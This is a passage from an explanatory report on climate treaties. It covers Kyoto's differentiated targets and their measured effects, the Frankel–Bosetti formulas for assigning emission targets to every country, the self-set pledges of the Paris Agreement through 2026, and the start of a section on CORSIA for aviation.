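Canada had promised to cut emissions by 6 percent and was far from doing so. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that it would leave the protocol. This would save $14 billion, which Kent's statement described as a transfer to other countries. That description fits the cost of buying enough allowances to comply. Maclean's' *Canada out of Kyoto* calls the sum penalties, but Kyoto had no fines. The formal notice, the United Nations' *Canada* (2011), made the withdrawal effective on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada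 left before anyone could find it in breach.

Kent also argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not cover the United States or China. He said it covered less than 30 percent of world emissions before that month's talks in Durban, South Africa, and less than 13 percent after them. Japan and Russia also refused targets for the second period. Exemptions and refusals had given other countries reasons to leave. Differentiated commitments carry this risk when large emitters compete in the same markets.

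The countries that remained aimed to cut emissions by an average of 18 percent from 1990 levels over 2013 to 2020, according to the research institute IISD. The second period could take effect only ninety days after 144 parties, three-quarters of the membership, had accepted it. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, just early enough for the targets to take effect on the period's last day. Until then the targets had no legal force under the protocol, although the EU, the largest participant, had already written its own into European law. Because there was no third period, a country that missed its second target had no later allowance from which to deduct the shortfall.

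### What Kyoto did to emissions

All 36 countries that took part throughout the first commitment period formally complied, according to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), which examined their final accounts. Nine emitted more than their targets and covered the difference with allowances or credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target. But the study estimated hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, so most of the margin came from the baselines and the Soviet collapse.

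To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without it. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a synthetic control method, which combines countries without targets into a comparison that closely matched members' emissions before the treaty. Members' emissions were about 7 percent lower than the comparison's. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied a similar method to the major emitters one at a time and found very little evidence of any reduction. The two results may be compatible, because an effect of a few percent can be detectable in an average over many countries but too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in one country's emissions.

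A fall in members' emissions helps the climate less if their factories' output moves abroad, which economists call leakage. The exemption made leakage a serious possibility because Kyoto had nothing like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) tested for leakage with data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. It compared each country's domestic carbon emissions with its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports.

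Countries that accept targets may be the ones whose emissions are already falling, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a Kyoto target. A government that likes multilateral treaties tends to join both, and the court has no obvious influence on emissions. They found that a target reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7 percent but left their carbon footprint unchanged. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. Their second paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), examined trade between pairs of countries and found that, because of Kyoto, countries with targets imported about 8 percent more carbon from countries without them.

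On these estimates, Kyoto moved emissions without reducing the world total, but the estimates need to be treated with caution. The data in the 2012 paper stop in 2007, a year before the first targets began to apply, so they capture only what governments and companies did in preparation. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before most members ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have boomed even without the protocol. Separating the effects of Kyoto from those of China's WTO membership is difficult even with good statistical controls. The 7 percent fall in domestic emissions looks more reliable, because Maamoun reached the same figure by a different method.

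### How the lists shaped later talks

Annex I followed no economic formula, and some of its classifications were odd from the start. Turkey had to give financial help, while Saudi Arabia, with about twice Turkey's income per person, could receive it. Singapore, Israel, Qatar and Kuwait had no targets.

The division nevertheless became harder to change as it matched the world economy less closely. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Australia proposed objective criteria for graduation and pointed out that six large emitters without targets, including China and Brazil, had higher incomes per person than Ukraine, which had a target. Japan wanted categories based on economic development. China and the G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, responded with a "firm rejection" of any such sorting (Rajamani, 2013, *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*). They held that the lists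 reflected historical responsibility as well as wealth, and feared that separate categories would split the bloc and weaken its bargaining power.

Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2014), in *Constructed peer groups and path dependence in international organizations*, tested whether the lists themselves had helped to form these blocs. They used records of which countries supported or opposed one another in the talks. Countries on the same side of the division tended to support each other even after allowing for differences in their circumstances, which suggests that a classification meant for one treaty had become a political identity. But the lists roughly matched the split between rich and poor countries in 1992, so statistics can only partly separate the effect of being on a list from the reasons for being put there.

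*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) argues instead that the lists were so rigid that more flexible arrangements developed within them. Turkey spent years trying to get off both lists. In 2001 the parties released it from the duty to give aid and recognised its "special circumstances", but kept it in Annex I. It joined Kyoto in 2009 without a target. Iceland argued that a single new smelter could overwhelm a small country's target, and won permission to exclude up to 1.6 million tonnes of emissions a year from such projects from its total. Only Iceland and Monaco asked to use the rule. Because Kyoto gave Australia and New Zealand different targets, it was also harder to explain why Singapore and Botswana should both have none. On this account, the Paris Agreement of 2015 extended an existing practice by having every country set its own pledge.

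Nearly all of the Kyoto Protocol's flexibility made things easier for countries that already had targets, and it brought in none of the large developing emitters. A bargain at Durban in 2011 ended their exemption. The EU would accept a second Kyoto period only if all countries committed to negotiating a new agreement that applied to everyone, and India held out until the last hours.

### The case for the exemption

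Kyoto's defenders start from the convention's promise that rich countries would lead. Asking poorer countries to accept limits before rich countries had made any cuts would have reversed that order. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* recounts that developing countries refused limits by pointing to countries' past emissions and current resources. Americans emitted more than ten times as much carbon dioxide per person as Indians. EU members accepted the first round of targets as fair on these grounds.

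The practical defence of setting targets only for rich countries is that there would have been no protocol otherwise, and the record supports this fairly well. At Berlin the African countries, China and India all refused new commitments. On the last night at Kyoto, the chairman struck out a draft article that would have let developing countries volunteer for targets, after China, India and others objected. Governments that opposed even voluntary targets were unlikely to accept a compulsory date for taking them on.

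The ozone treaty shows that developing countries could accept such a date, but they had a fund to cover their extra costs, and substitutes were getting cheaper. In 1997 nobody was offering to pay for replacing the world's coal plants. The argument for waiting also grew stronger after Kyoto, because the largest rich emitter never joined. When Australia and Japan asked for graduation in 2008, developing countries could reply that they were still waiting for rich countries to take the lead, as promised in 1992.

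## Formulas that assign every country a target for the century

By 2008 the United States and the large developing countries were each waiting for the other to act. In *An Elaborated Proposal for a Global Climate Policy Architecture* (2009), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel designed a schedule meant to satisfy both. It gives each region of the world an emission limit for each five-year period up to 2100, although most of Africa is exempt until it can measure its emissions. Developing countries' first limits equal their business-as-usual emissions. These countries start cutting emissions some decades later and make their deepest cuts towards the end of the century. Frankel later revised the plan with Valentina Bosetti, an economist in Milan.

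### What governments would refuse

Frankel based his proposal on seven constraints describing what he expected governments to refuse. Other proposals of the time started from a safe level of carbon dioxide, an equal right to emit for every person, or a comparison of costs and benefits.

- The United States will not accept targets unless China and other large developing countries accept targets at the same time.
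- Developing countries will make no economic sacrifice at first.
- Later, they will make no sacrifice that differs in kind from those richer countries made before them.
- No country can be rewarded in the long run for raising its emissions far above their 1990 level before it joined.
- No country will join if it expects the agreement to cost more than 1 percent of its income over the century.
- No country will keep to a target that costs it more than 5 percent of its income in any one period.
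- If one major country leaves, others may follow until the agreement collapses.

He thought the American and Chinese demands could both be met only if every country accepted a binding limit in the same agreement, with developing countries' limits starting at business as usual. The two cost ceilings are guesses, and the later papers call them arbitrary.

### Why a business-as-usual cap still binds

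Even a limit equal to a country's business-as-usual emissions keeps leakage from raising the world total. Business as usual is what the country would emit without an agreement. Under an agreement, leakage from countries with strict limits would push its emissions above that level. A country with a cap could still take in relocated steel mills, but it would have to cut emissions elsewhere or buy permits to cover the mills' emissions.

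The cap also allows a country to sell permits. Suppose a country's cap is 1,000 million tonnes and it can avoid 50 million of them at $10 a tonne. If permits sell for $20, it can emit 950 million tonnes, sell permits for the other 50 million, and make a profit of $500 million. Bosetti and Frankel (2011), in *Politically Feasible Emission Target Formulas to Attain 460 ppm CO2 Concentrations*, expected many such trades because China was building about 100 power plants a year. Building a clean plant there instead of a new coal plant costs far less than closing a working coal plant in the United States.

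Inflated projections would undo both effects. If the country in the example persuades others that its business as usual is 1,100 million tonnes, it can take in relocated industry that emits 100 million tonnes without exceeding its cap. It can also change nothing and sell 100 million permits, and the buyers then emit that much more. The Kyoto Protocol had the same problem, known as hot air. Bosetti and Frankel estimate that Ukraine's pledge for 2020 was 44 percent above business as usual.

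Frankel's remedy is to have independent experts make the projections and update them every decade. The updates are meant to keep a country that grows faster than expected from facing costs high enough to make it leave the agreement. But they also mean that a country that builds clean power plants lowers its next projection and so its next cap, which is a form of baseline inflation. To limit this, the plan gives business as usual less weight once a country starts to cut, and ties its limit increasingly to its 1990 emissions. In the 2009 schedule, however, India and its neighbours, which are among the countries with the longest exemptions, stay at business as usual until 2050, so for four decades their caps would depend on projections they could influence.

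### The formula term by term

Frankel originally planned for a country to start cutting emissions when its income passed $3,000 per person or its emissions approached one tonne of carbon per person (about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide). From then on, the formula sets the country's limit by adjusting its business-as-usual emissions by three terms. It adds the terms in logarithms, so for small changes each term is roughly a percentage change in the limit.

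- **Progressive reductions:** a cut equal to the EU's Kyoto cut below business as usual, plus 0.14 × log(the country's income per head ÷ the EU's in 2007).
- **Latecomer catch-up:** a change of 0.2115 − 0.34 × log(the country's recent emissions ÷ its 1990 emissions).
- **Gradual equalisation:** a change of −0.1 × log(the country's emissions per head ÷ the world average).

The figure of 0.14 comes from the Kyoto targets. Among the countries that accepted them, 10 percent higher income per head was associated with a cut about 1.4 percentage points larger, measured against business as usual. A country with half the EU's income per head would therefore cut about 10 percentage points less than the EU did.

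The catch-up term moves a country's limit back towards its 1990 emissions. Frankel chose the term's coefficient and constant to reproduce a US Senate bill and a South Korean plan to hold emissions flat. A country whose emissions have tripled since 1990 has to cut a further 15 percent. The constant loosens the limit, so the term as a whole gives a looser limit to a country whose emissions have risen by less than about 86 percent. In the 2011 version, the coefficient is 0.773 and the constant is 0.54, which makes the extra cut for tripled emissions about 27 percent.

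The formula starts to equalise emissions per head only in the 2050s. At each step, a country that emits twice the world average per head then has to cut about 7 percent more, while a country at half the average may emit about 7 percent more. A step is a decade in the 2009 paper and five years in later ones. Even with five-year steps, about a third of any gap would remain after fifty years if no other term applied.

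In their 2014 article, Bosetti and Frankel re-estimated the numbers from the pledges for 2020 that governments made after the Copenhagen conference. The estimated effect of income was between 0.13 and 0.16, close to the Kyoto figure. They also simplified the catch-up term. From a country's second period of cuts onward, its limit before the income adjustment is a weighted average, in logarithms, of business-as-usual emissions (60 percent) and 1990 emissions (40 percent).

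The table shows the limits for the United States, a rich country, and China, a middle-income one, in the 2009 version with earlier start dates. Until 2050, the US limits follow bills that were then before Congress. China's limits follow the formula from 2030 on.

| | US limit, share of business as usual | US limit, billion tonnes of CO2 | China's limit, share of business as usual | China's limit, billion tonnes of CO2 |
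|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 4.4 | 100% | 10.2 |
| 2030 | 46% | 4.3 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 2035 | 37% | 3.6 | 64% | 8.3 |
| 2040 | 31% | 3.2 | 54% | 7.8 |

Under business as usual, China's emissions are projected to reach 11.6 billion tonnes in 2030, so it has to avoid about 2.1 billion tonnes to meet its limit. By 2035 the projection rises to 13.0 billion while the limit falls to 8.3 billion, so the amount to avoid more than doubles, to about 4.7 billion.

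The schedule is also less progressive than the income term suggests. The United States, starting in 2015, and China, starting in 2030, each have fifteen years to cut emissions to 46 percent of business as usual. Yet China's projected income per head in 2030 is about a sixth of the American figure in 2015. The catch-up term offsets most of the allowance for lower income. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that richer countries had never made such cuts at that level of income.

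### What the limits would achieve and cost

Frankel and Bosetti tested the limits in WITCH, a model of the economy, energy use and climate that a Milan research institute built. Without any policy, the model projects more than 700 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air and about 4°C of warming by 2100.

| Version | CO2 in 2100 | Warming by 2100 | Cost, share of world income | Regions above the 1% ceiling |
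|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, later start dates | About 500 ppm | 3°C | 0.24% | None |
| 2009, earlier start dates | 500 ppm | 3°C | 0.65% | China (1.1%) |
| 2011 | 460 ppm | 2.8°C | 1.4% | Eight of eleven, led by China (3.4%) and the Middle East and North Africa (2.9%) |
| 2014 | 500 ppm | 3°C | Under 0.7% | Middle East and North Africa (2.2%), Russia and other transition economies (1.2%), China (1.1%) |

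In all the 500 ppm versions, no region's cost exceeds the ceiling of 5 percent of income in any one period. In the 460 ppm version, some regions exceed it after 2065, and late in the century the cost passes 11 percent of income for both China and the transition economies. The ceiling on single periods matters because the costs in the table are discounted at 5 percent a year, so $100 lost eighty years from now counts as about $2.

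In 2009 the leaders of the G8 group of large economies set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C. No version of the formula that stays near the cost ceilings comes close to that goal. In a longer draft of the 2014 article, Bosetti and Frankel tightened the emissions limits enough to hold warming to 2.3°C. The cost rose to about 2 percent of world income, and the United States, China and India all exceeded the 1 percent ceiling.

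These figures depend heavily on assumptions about technology. For the same concentration of 500 ppm, the carbon price in 2100 is $700 to $800 a tonne in the 2009 paper and a little over $250 in the 2014 article. The second price is lower mainly because the later model includes power plants that burn plant matter and bury the carbon dioxide.

The formula determines how much a country must cut after it graduates, but not when it graduates. Dates based on the income and emission thresholds made costs too high for some regions, so the modellers changed them by hand. China's first cut comes in 2040 or 2030 in the 2009 paper, in 2025 in the 460 ppm version and in 2050 in the 2014 article. The date for the Middle East and North Africa moved from 2025 to 2065 after the modellers included oil exporters' lost sales. Governments would still have to negotiate these dates, which have divided them since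 Berlin.

The costs in the table compare the agreement with a world that has no climate policy. A government deciding whether to stay would compare staying with leaving while the others remain. Bosetti and Frankel found that, by this comparison, the cost to the Middle East and North Africa falls from 2.2 to 0.8 percent, because the region loses oil sales whether or not it belongs. India's cost rises from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, because by leaving it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Every region's cost is at or below 1 percent, with China's at 1 percent.

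They took this as a sign that cooperation could last if leaving cost a country around 1 percent of its income in lost trade or reputation. But they acknowledged that nobody has devised a serious penalty that governments will accept. China's position at the ceiling is a particular problem because its departure would raise world emissions more than any other region's.

### Other formulas

The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed a simpler formula, contraction and convergence, in the 1990s. Governments would agree on a shrinking limit for world emissions and move every country's share towards equal emissions per head by a set date. If that date were early, poor countries would soon have spare permits and rich countries would have to buy them. Frankel thought rich countries would never accept the cost, so his own equalisation term starts late and works slowly.

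In a multistage scheme, countries move to stricter kinds of commitment as they pass agreed thresholds. *Future mitigation commitments* (Winkler, Brouns and Kartha, 2006) divided developing countries into four groups according to their emissions since 1990, their means and their scope for cheap cuts. Newly industrialised countries such as South Korea and rapidly industrialising ones such as China and Brazil would take on measurable obligations, with financial help from rich countries. India, in the next group, would promise policies without numerical targets, and the least developed countries would have no measurable obligations. Countries would change groups automatically when they met agreed triggers, unlike in Frankel's plan, but the scheme requires sorting developing countries into groups, which China and the G-77 bloc had firmly rejected.

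Common but differentiated convergence, which Niklas Höhne, Michel den Elzen and Martin Weiss proposed in 2006, combines the two ideas. Rich countries cut their emissions per head to a low common level over a fixed number of years, such as forty. A developing country gets the same number of years to reach that level, but its period starts only when its emissions per head reach a set percentage of the world average. When other countries cut their emissions, the average and the threshold fall, so countries that are still waiting reach the threshold sooner. Poor countries get a delay but no surplus permits to sell, so the scheme costs rich countries less than contraction and convergence and gives poor countries less reason to join early.

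### Can a formula bind later governments?

A government may sincerely promise steep emissions cuts by 2050 but find that making them is not in its interest when they fall due, a problem known as time inconsistency. Frankel therefore proposes negotiating firm numerical targets for one short period at a time, within a framework that lasts the century. Leaders would then be accountable for targets that fall due while they may still be in office, and each success would build trust for the next round. His model is the postwar trade system, in which fifty years of negotiating rounds lowered tariffs further than anyone could have predicted at the start.

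Short periods make the next target more believable but do much less for later ones, which matter most to a company deciding whether to build a coal plant that will run for decades. The company needs to know the carbon price in 2040, but the framework leaves that to negotiators who can change the formula's numbers. A government about to face its first real cut would have good reason to ask for softer numbers. Bosetti and Frankel themselves made exceptions for China and the transition economies when they aimed for 460 ppm. They regretted this, since much of the formula's appeal was that it treated every country alike.

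Costs also arrive late. In the 2014 version, no region loses more than 1.2 percent of its income in any period before 2050, but the transition economies later lose close to 5 percent. A developing country could sell permits for decades and leave the agreement when its own cuts began. Bosetti and Frankel accept that its earlier profits would not keep it from leaving. The comparison with trade is weak here, because a country that leaves a trade agreement can lose export markets at once, while one that leaves a climate agreement still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

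The argument is also circular. Late cuts are affordable only if companies switch to clean technology early, and companies will switch early only if they believe the cuts will happen. If they doubt it, they build more coal plants, which makes the cuts more expensive and gives governments a stronger reason to abandon them. The cost ceilings make the cuts more credible by removing the largest temptations to leave the agreement, but they cannot guarantee that the cuts will happen.

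### From setting targets to scoring pledges

Governments chose a looser system at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010, where countries named their own targets for 2020. The most likely reasons lie in the plan itself. Frankel expected that business-as-usual limits would outrage environmentalists and businesses in rich countries, and that any binding limit that began at the same time as America's would outrage China. The United States could not have carried out its part either, because the Senate did not pass the emissions cap that the House of Representatives had approved in June 2009. A common formula would also have forced governments to settle how much past emissions should count and whether people everywhere have an equal claim to emit, while self-set pledges let them leave both questions open.

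Part of the plan's first stage came about anyway. China pledged to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent, and India by 20 to 25 percent. Bosetti and Frankel estimated that both pledges were roughly business as usual. But the emissions allowed under a target per unit of output rise with the economy, so such a target does not stop a country from taking in relocated industry. The pledges also gave China and India no permits to sell.

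Bosetti and Frankel (2014), in *A Pre-Lima Scorecard for Evaluating Which Countries Are Doing their Fair Share*, later used the formula to assess the 2020 pledges of 30 countries, counting the EU as one. They measured each pledge against a baseline halfway between the country's 2005 emissions and its business-as-usual emissions for 2020. Again, a 10 percent higher income per person went with a cut about 1.4 percentage points larger. The fitted line implies no cut from the baseline for a country with an income of $10,000 per person and a cut of about a fifth for one with $40,000. Income and past emissions together explained 74 percent of the variation in pledges.

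Indonesia's pledge was the most ambitious for its circumstances. Moldova, Singapore and Turkey fell furthest short. Singapore had promised to emit 7 percent less than business as usual, which was still 23 percent above its 2005 emissions. China and the United States were both slightly below the line, and Bosetti and Frankel judged that each was doing about its fair share.

That judgement needs care, because they drew the line through the pledges themselves. If every country had promised half as much, the line would have been lower and the average country would still have appeared to do its share. Their paper explicitly treats dividing the effort as a separate question from how large the total should be. The results also show how the idea of a fair share had shifted. Emissions in 1990 no longer had any detectable influence on the pledges, and 2005 had replaced 1990 as the reference year. Countries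 whose emissions had grown quickly between those years no longer had to make up for it, although the 2009 plan had ruled out rewarding such growth.

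## The Paris Agreement: self-set pledges renewed every five years

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 turned the self-set targets of Copenhagen and Cancún into a permanent system. Each country files a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a pledge on how far it will cut or limit its emissions, and replaces it every five years with one that is supposed to go further. No formula or list fixes the size of a pledge. By January 2017, Biniaz counted plans from more than 190 states that together produced roughly 99 percent of world emissions.

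### How countries sort themselves

Self-set pledges let governments drop Kyoto's two groups without agreeing on new ones. During the negotiations, some proposed defining "developed" and "developing" countries by the old Annex I list. The proposal failed, and the agreement uses both terms without defining them. Biniaz thinks it highly unlikely that the parties could ever agree on definitions.

Article 4 says that developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute targets for their whole economies, and encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. That encouragement is the closest the agreement comes to graduation, and it has no date or threshold. Some developing countries wanted the provision on developed countries because they feared that rich countries would use their new freedom to retreat from absolute targets. The United States accepted that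 provision only as a recommendation.

Biniaz thinks the poorest countries and the small island states could probably have had a full exemption, but they did not ask for one. Many wanted to be among the countries that contribute, and they settled for permission to submit strategies and plans in a looser form.

### What the agreement requires

The binding duties are procedural. Every party must prepare a pledge, file a new one every five years, take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. Parties are not required to reach their targets. A country that pledges a 30 percent cut, makes a serious effort and manages 20 percent has still complied with the agreement.

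The International Court of Justice read these duties fairly strictly in its 2025 opinion. It held that pledges must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and grow more demanding over time, and that governments must make a real effort to carry them out. But the opinion is advisory, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish countries.

Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined progress with the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first ended in 2023, and governments were supposed to use it when writing the pledges due in 2025. Because the stocktake covers only combined progress, it doesn't require any government to account for its own share of a shortfall.

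### Peaks, intensity targets and net-zero years

Many countries have set their own phased schedules under the Paris Agreement, which does not include a common one. They pledge first to slow the growth of their emissions or bring them to a peak, then to make a modest cut, and finally to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit.

Britain's emissions have been falling for decades. It has pledged to cut them to 68 percent below 1990 levels by 2030, to 81 percent below by 2035, and to net zero by 2050. Most of the cuts are therefore due by 2035.

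China has promised to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Its pledge for 2035 is to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak. *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025) reports that analysts consider this easy to achieve. Even if the peak comes as late as 2030, a 10 percent cut by 2035 amounts to 2 percentage points a year. Net zero by 2060 would then require 3.6 points a year for 25 years. China could also inflate the baseline, because its emissions may not have peaked yet. An extra 100 million tonnes in the peak year would allow it to emit at least 90 million tonnes more in 2035.

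In 2022, India pledged to cut emissions per unit of economic output to 45 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. If its economy grew by 6 percent a year from 2005 to 2030, India could meet this target even as its total emissions rose to nearly 2.4 times their 2005 level. India named no peak year and set a net-zero target for 2070.

The combined pledges follow the same pattern. In 2025 the UN climate secretariat analysed 64 new plans and found that those countries' emissions would peak before 2030, stand 17 percent below 2019 levels in 2035 and fall sharply afterwards (Insurance Journal, *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035*, 2025). Most of the 64 aim for net zero by 2050, which leaves about five-sixths of the reduction to be made between 2035 and 2050.

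### The pledges due in 2025

The new pledges were formally due in February 2025, and the secretariat then asked for them by the end of September. Only 64 parties, about a third, had filed by then. China, India and the EU were all late, according to bne IntelliNews' *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*. By 9 November 2026 the number had reached 163 out of 194, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for that month's climate conference. Filing a pledge is one of the agreement's few binding duties, and most governments did so after the deadline.

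Each year UNEP compares the pledges with what the temperature goals would require. Its October 2026 report concluded that warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. That path requires emissions to fall 45 percent from 2025 levels by 2035. If countries fully carry out their pledges, emissions would fall 11 to 15 percent, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported.

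The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions expected in a given year under countries' pledges and the level a temperature goal requires. For 2035 it is 16 billion tonnes for the best remaining 1.5°C path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. Both gap figures assume that the conditional parts of the pledges are met, which developing countries will do only if they receive outside help. The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the path UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. The new figure is 9 billion tonnes lower because UNEP replaced that path, which was no longer possible, with one that allows more warming.

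The table compares UNEP's warming projections for 2100, from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with a research group's projections from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| If countries carry out | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
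| Those pledges and net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

The pledges for the next decade reduce the warming expected from current policies by only 0.1 or 0.2°C. The net-zero targets reduce it by another half a degree, but they fall due between 2040 and 2070, mostly in 2050. Most of the promised improvement therefore depends on future governments.

### The United States leaves

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It had left once before, in November 2020, and rejoined within months under President Biden. The latest withdrawal ended the Biden government's pledge to cut emissions by at least 61 percent from 2005 levels by 2035, which shows that a country can cancel a ten-year pledge with a year's notice. The United States has also announced that it will leave the 1992 climate convention, an exit due in 2027 according to EconoTimes'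 *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

The United States is the only country to have withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* (2026). Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside it, but they never joined. Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, stayed in. It filed its new pledge late, in November 2026, and with a looser emissions limit, according to *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026). Countries set their own pledges, so a reluctant government can do less without facing the diplomatic consequences of leaving. The lack of further withdrawals is therefore weak evidence of commitment.

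Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP also measures the gap between what countries pledge and what their policies will deliver. That gap appeared to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP no longer counted a large pledge that the United States was not going to meet.

### Did Paris trade depth for membership?

One view is that governments got nearly every country to join the Paris Agreement by requiring almost nothing. Another is that light obligations were a starting point for getting countries to join, and that repeated rounds of pledging raise ambition as technology improves and governments see one another act.

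The small projected difference between near-term pledges and current policies supports the first view, because it means the agreement lacks depth. Russia and Turkey filed pledges that looked weaker than the policies they already had. By late 2025 no member of the G20, the group of the largest economies, had strengthened its target for 2030, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*. Participation is also thin if it means being bound by a substantive limit, because Paris makes no country's target binding.

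Supporters of the second view compare the present outlook with the one before Paris. Emissions in 2035 were then on course to be 20 to 48 percent higher, but by November 2025 the UN secretariat expected them to fall by about 12 percent, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025). Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. On this view, the gap between pledges and policies is small partly because governments turned their earlier pledges into policies.

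That comparison probably gives Paris too much credit. The secretariat's pre-Paris projections came from scenarios with little or no climate policy, including one with very high coal use that many researchers now consider implausible. Solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected, because of competition among manufacturers as well as governments' climate policies. The expected cut has since shrunk from 12 percent. In October 2026 the secretariat put it at 6 percent below 2019 levels, or 9 percent if the conditional parts of pledges are counted, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The later estimate leaves out the United States and uses pledges whose contents the secretariat previously had to guess.

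Successive pledges by the same country are a more direct test. At Copenhagen, China pledged to cut emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 percent. Extended to 2030 at the same yearly rate, that would have been a cut of 57 to 63 percent, and China's first Paris pledge, in 2015, was 60 to 65 percent. For India, the same calculation gives 31 to 38 percent, and its first Paris pledge was 33 to 35 percent. Although both countries pledged larger cuts in 2015, they were hardly promising to cut faster. India's 2022 pledge of 45 percent was clearly faster, and China's revised pledge of more than 65 percent was slightly faster.

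The latest round is the strongest evidence against the second view, that the rounds build ambition by themselves. If they did, the third round should have improved the outlook, even with the United States leaving. Climate Action Tracker's warming projection for current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, and its projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change when the new pledges came in. The record fits a narrower claim, that Paris helped in its first years, when clean energy was getting cheaper and large governments wanted to act, but cannot keep ambition rising when they do not.

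### The dispute moves to money and review

The Paris Agreement keeps the old division between rich and poor countries mainly in its provisions on assistance. Developed countries have a collective duty to provide money to developing ones, and other countries may contribute voluntarily. The agreement does not define "developed", so governments now argue about who should pay, where they used to argue about who should have a target.

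The draft decision for the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, included both sides of this argument in consecutive paragraphs. The first acknowledged developed countries' historical responsibility and blamed the present situation partly on their failure to deliver. The second welcomed larger contributions from other countries as their capability grows, "on a voluntary basis". Another paragraph made developing countries' ability to strengthen their pledges depend on support from rich countries. Article 5 of the ozone treaty has a similar provision, but that treaty also sets fixed limits.

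Governments never adopted the text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a later version because it did not clearly call for less fossil fuel use, while many developing countries objected to the lack of progress on finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the failure. They write for the Third World Network, which generally supports developing countries' positions.

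Finance pledges also depend on baselines. In 2025 governments agreed to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported that in Antalya they could not agree on what amount to triple. The target would be about $120 billion a year if based on the $40 billion or so that rich countries had earlier promised by 2025, but about $78 billion if based on the $26 billion or so that UNEP estimates they gave in 2023.

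The rules for reporting and review give easier terms only to "those developing countries that need it in the light of their capacities." In 2018 the parties agreed that each developing country would decide for itself whether it needed them, but would have to name the rule it could not meet, explain why, and estimate when it would improve. In effect, each country sets its own grace period. By October 2026, 137 parties had filed their first full progress reports, which cover about 85 percent of world emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

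Those reports allow outsiders to check a country's progress against its own pledge. Comparing countries is harder, because one promises an absolute cut in emissions, another a peak in emissions, and a third a lower ratio of emissions to output. Negotiators in Antalya failed to agree on guidance about the features a pledge should have and put the question on the agenda for the next session.

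## Aviation and shipping: exemptions with an end date

Most countries' Paris pledges leave out emissions from international flights and voyages, which governments regulate through two UN agencies. In 2016, governments at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agreed on a scheme that gave large developing countries until 2027 to take part. In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved one set of rules for every ship, but they have still not adopted it.

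### How CORSIA brings countries in

The aviation scheme is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. When total emissions on covered routes exceed a baseline, airlines have to offset the excess, but the scheme does not cap any airline's emissions. Airlines can buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, such as by protecting forests or supplying cleaner stoves, or use cleaner fuel. ICAO's *Resolution A42-22* sets out three phases.

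| Phase | Who takes part | Number of states | Offsets required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–23 | Volunteers | 88, rising to 115 | None |
| First, 2024–26 | Volunteers | 126, rising to 130 | 55.6 million tonnes for 2024 alone |
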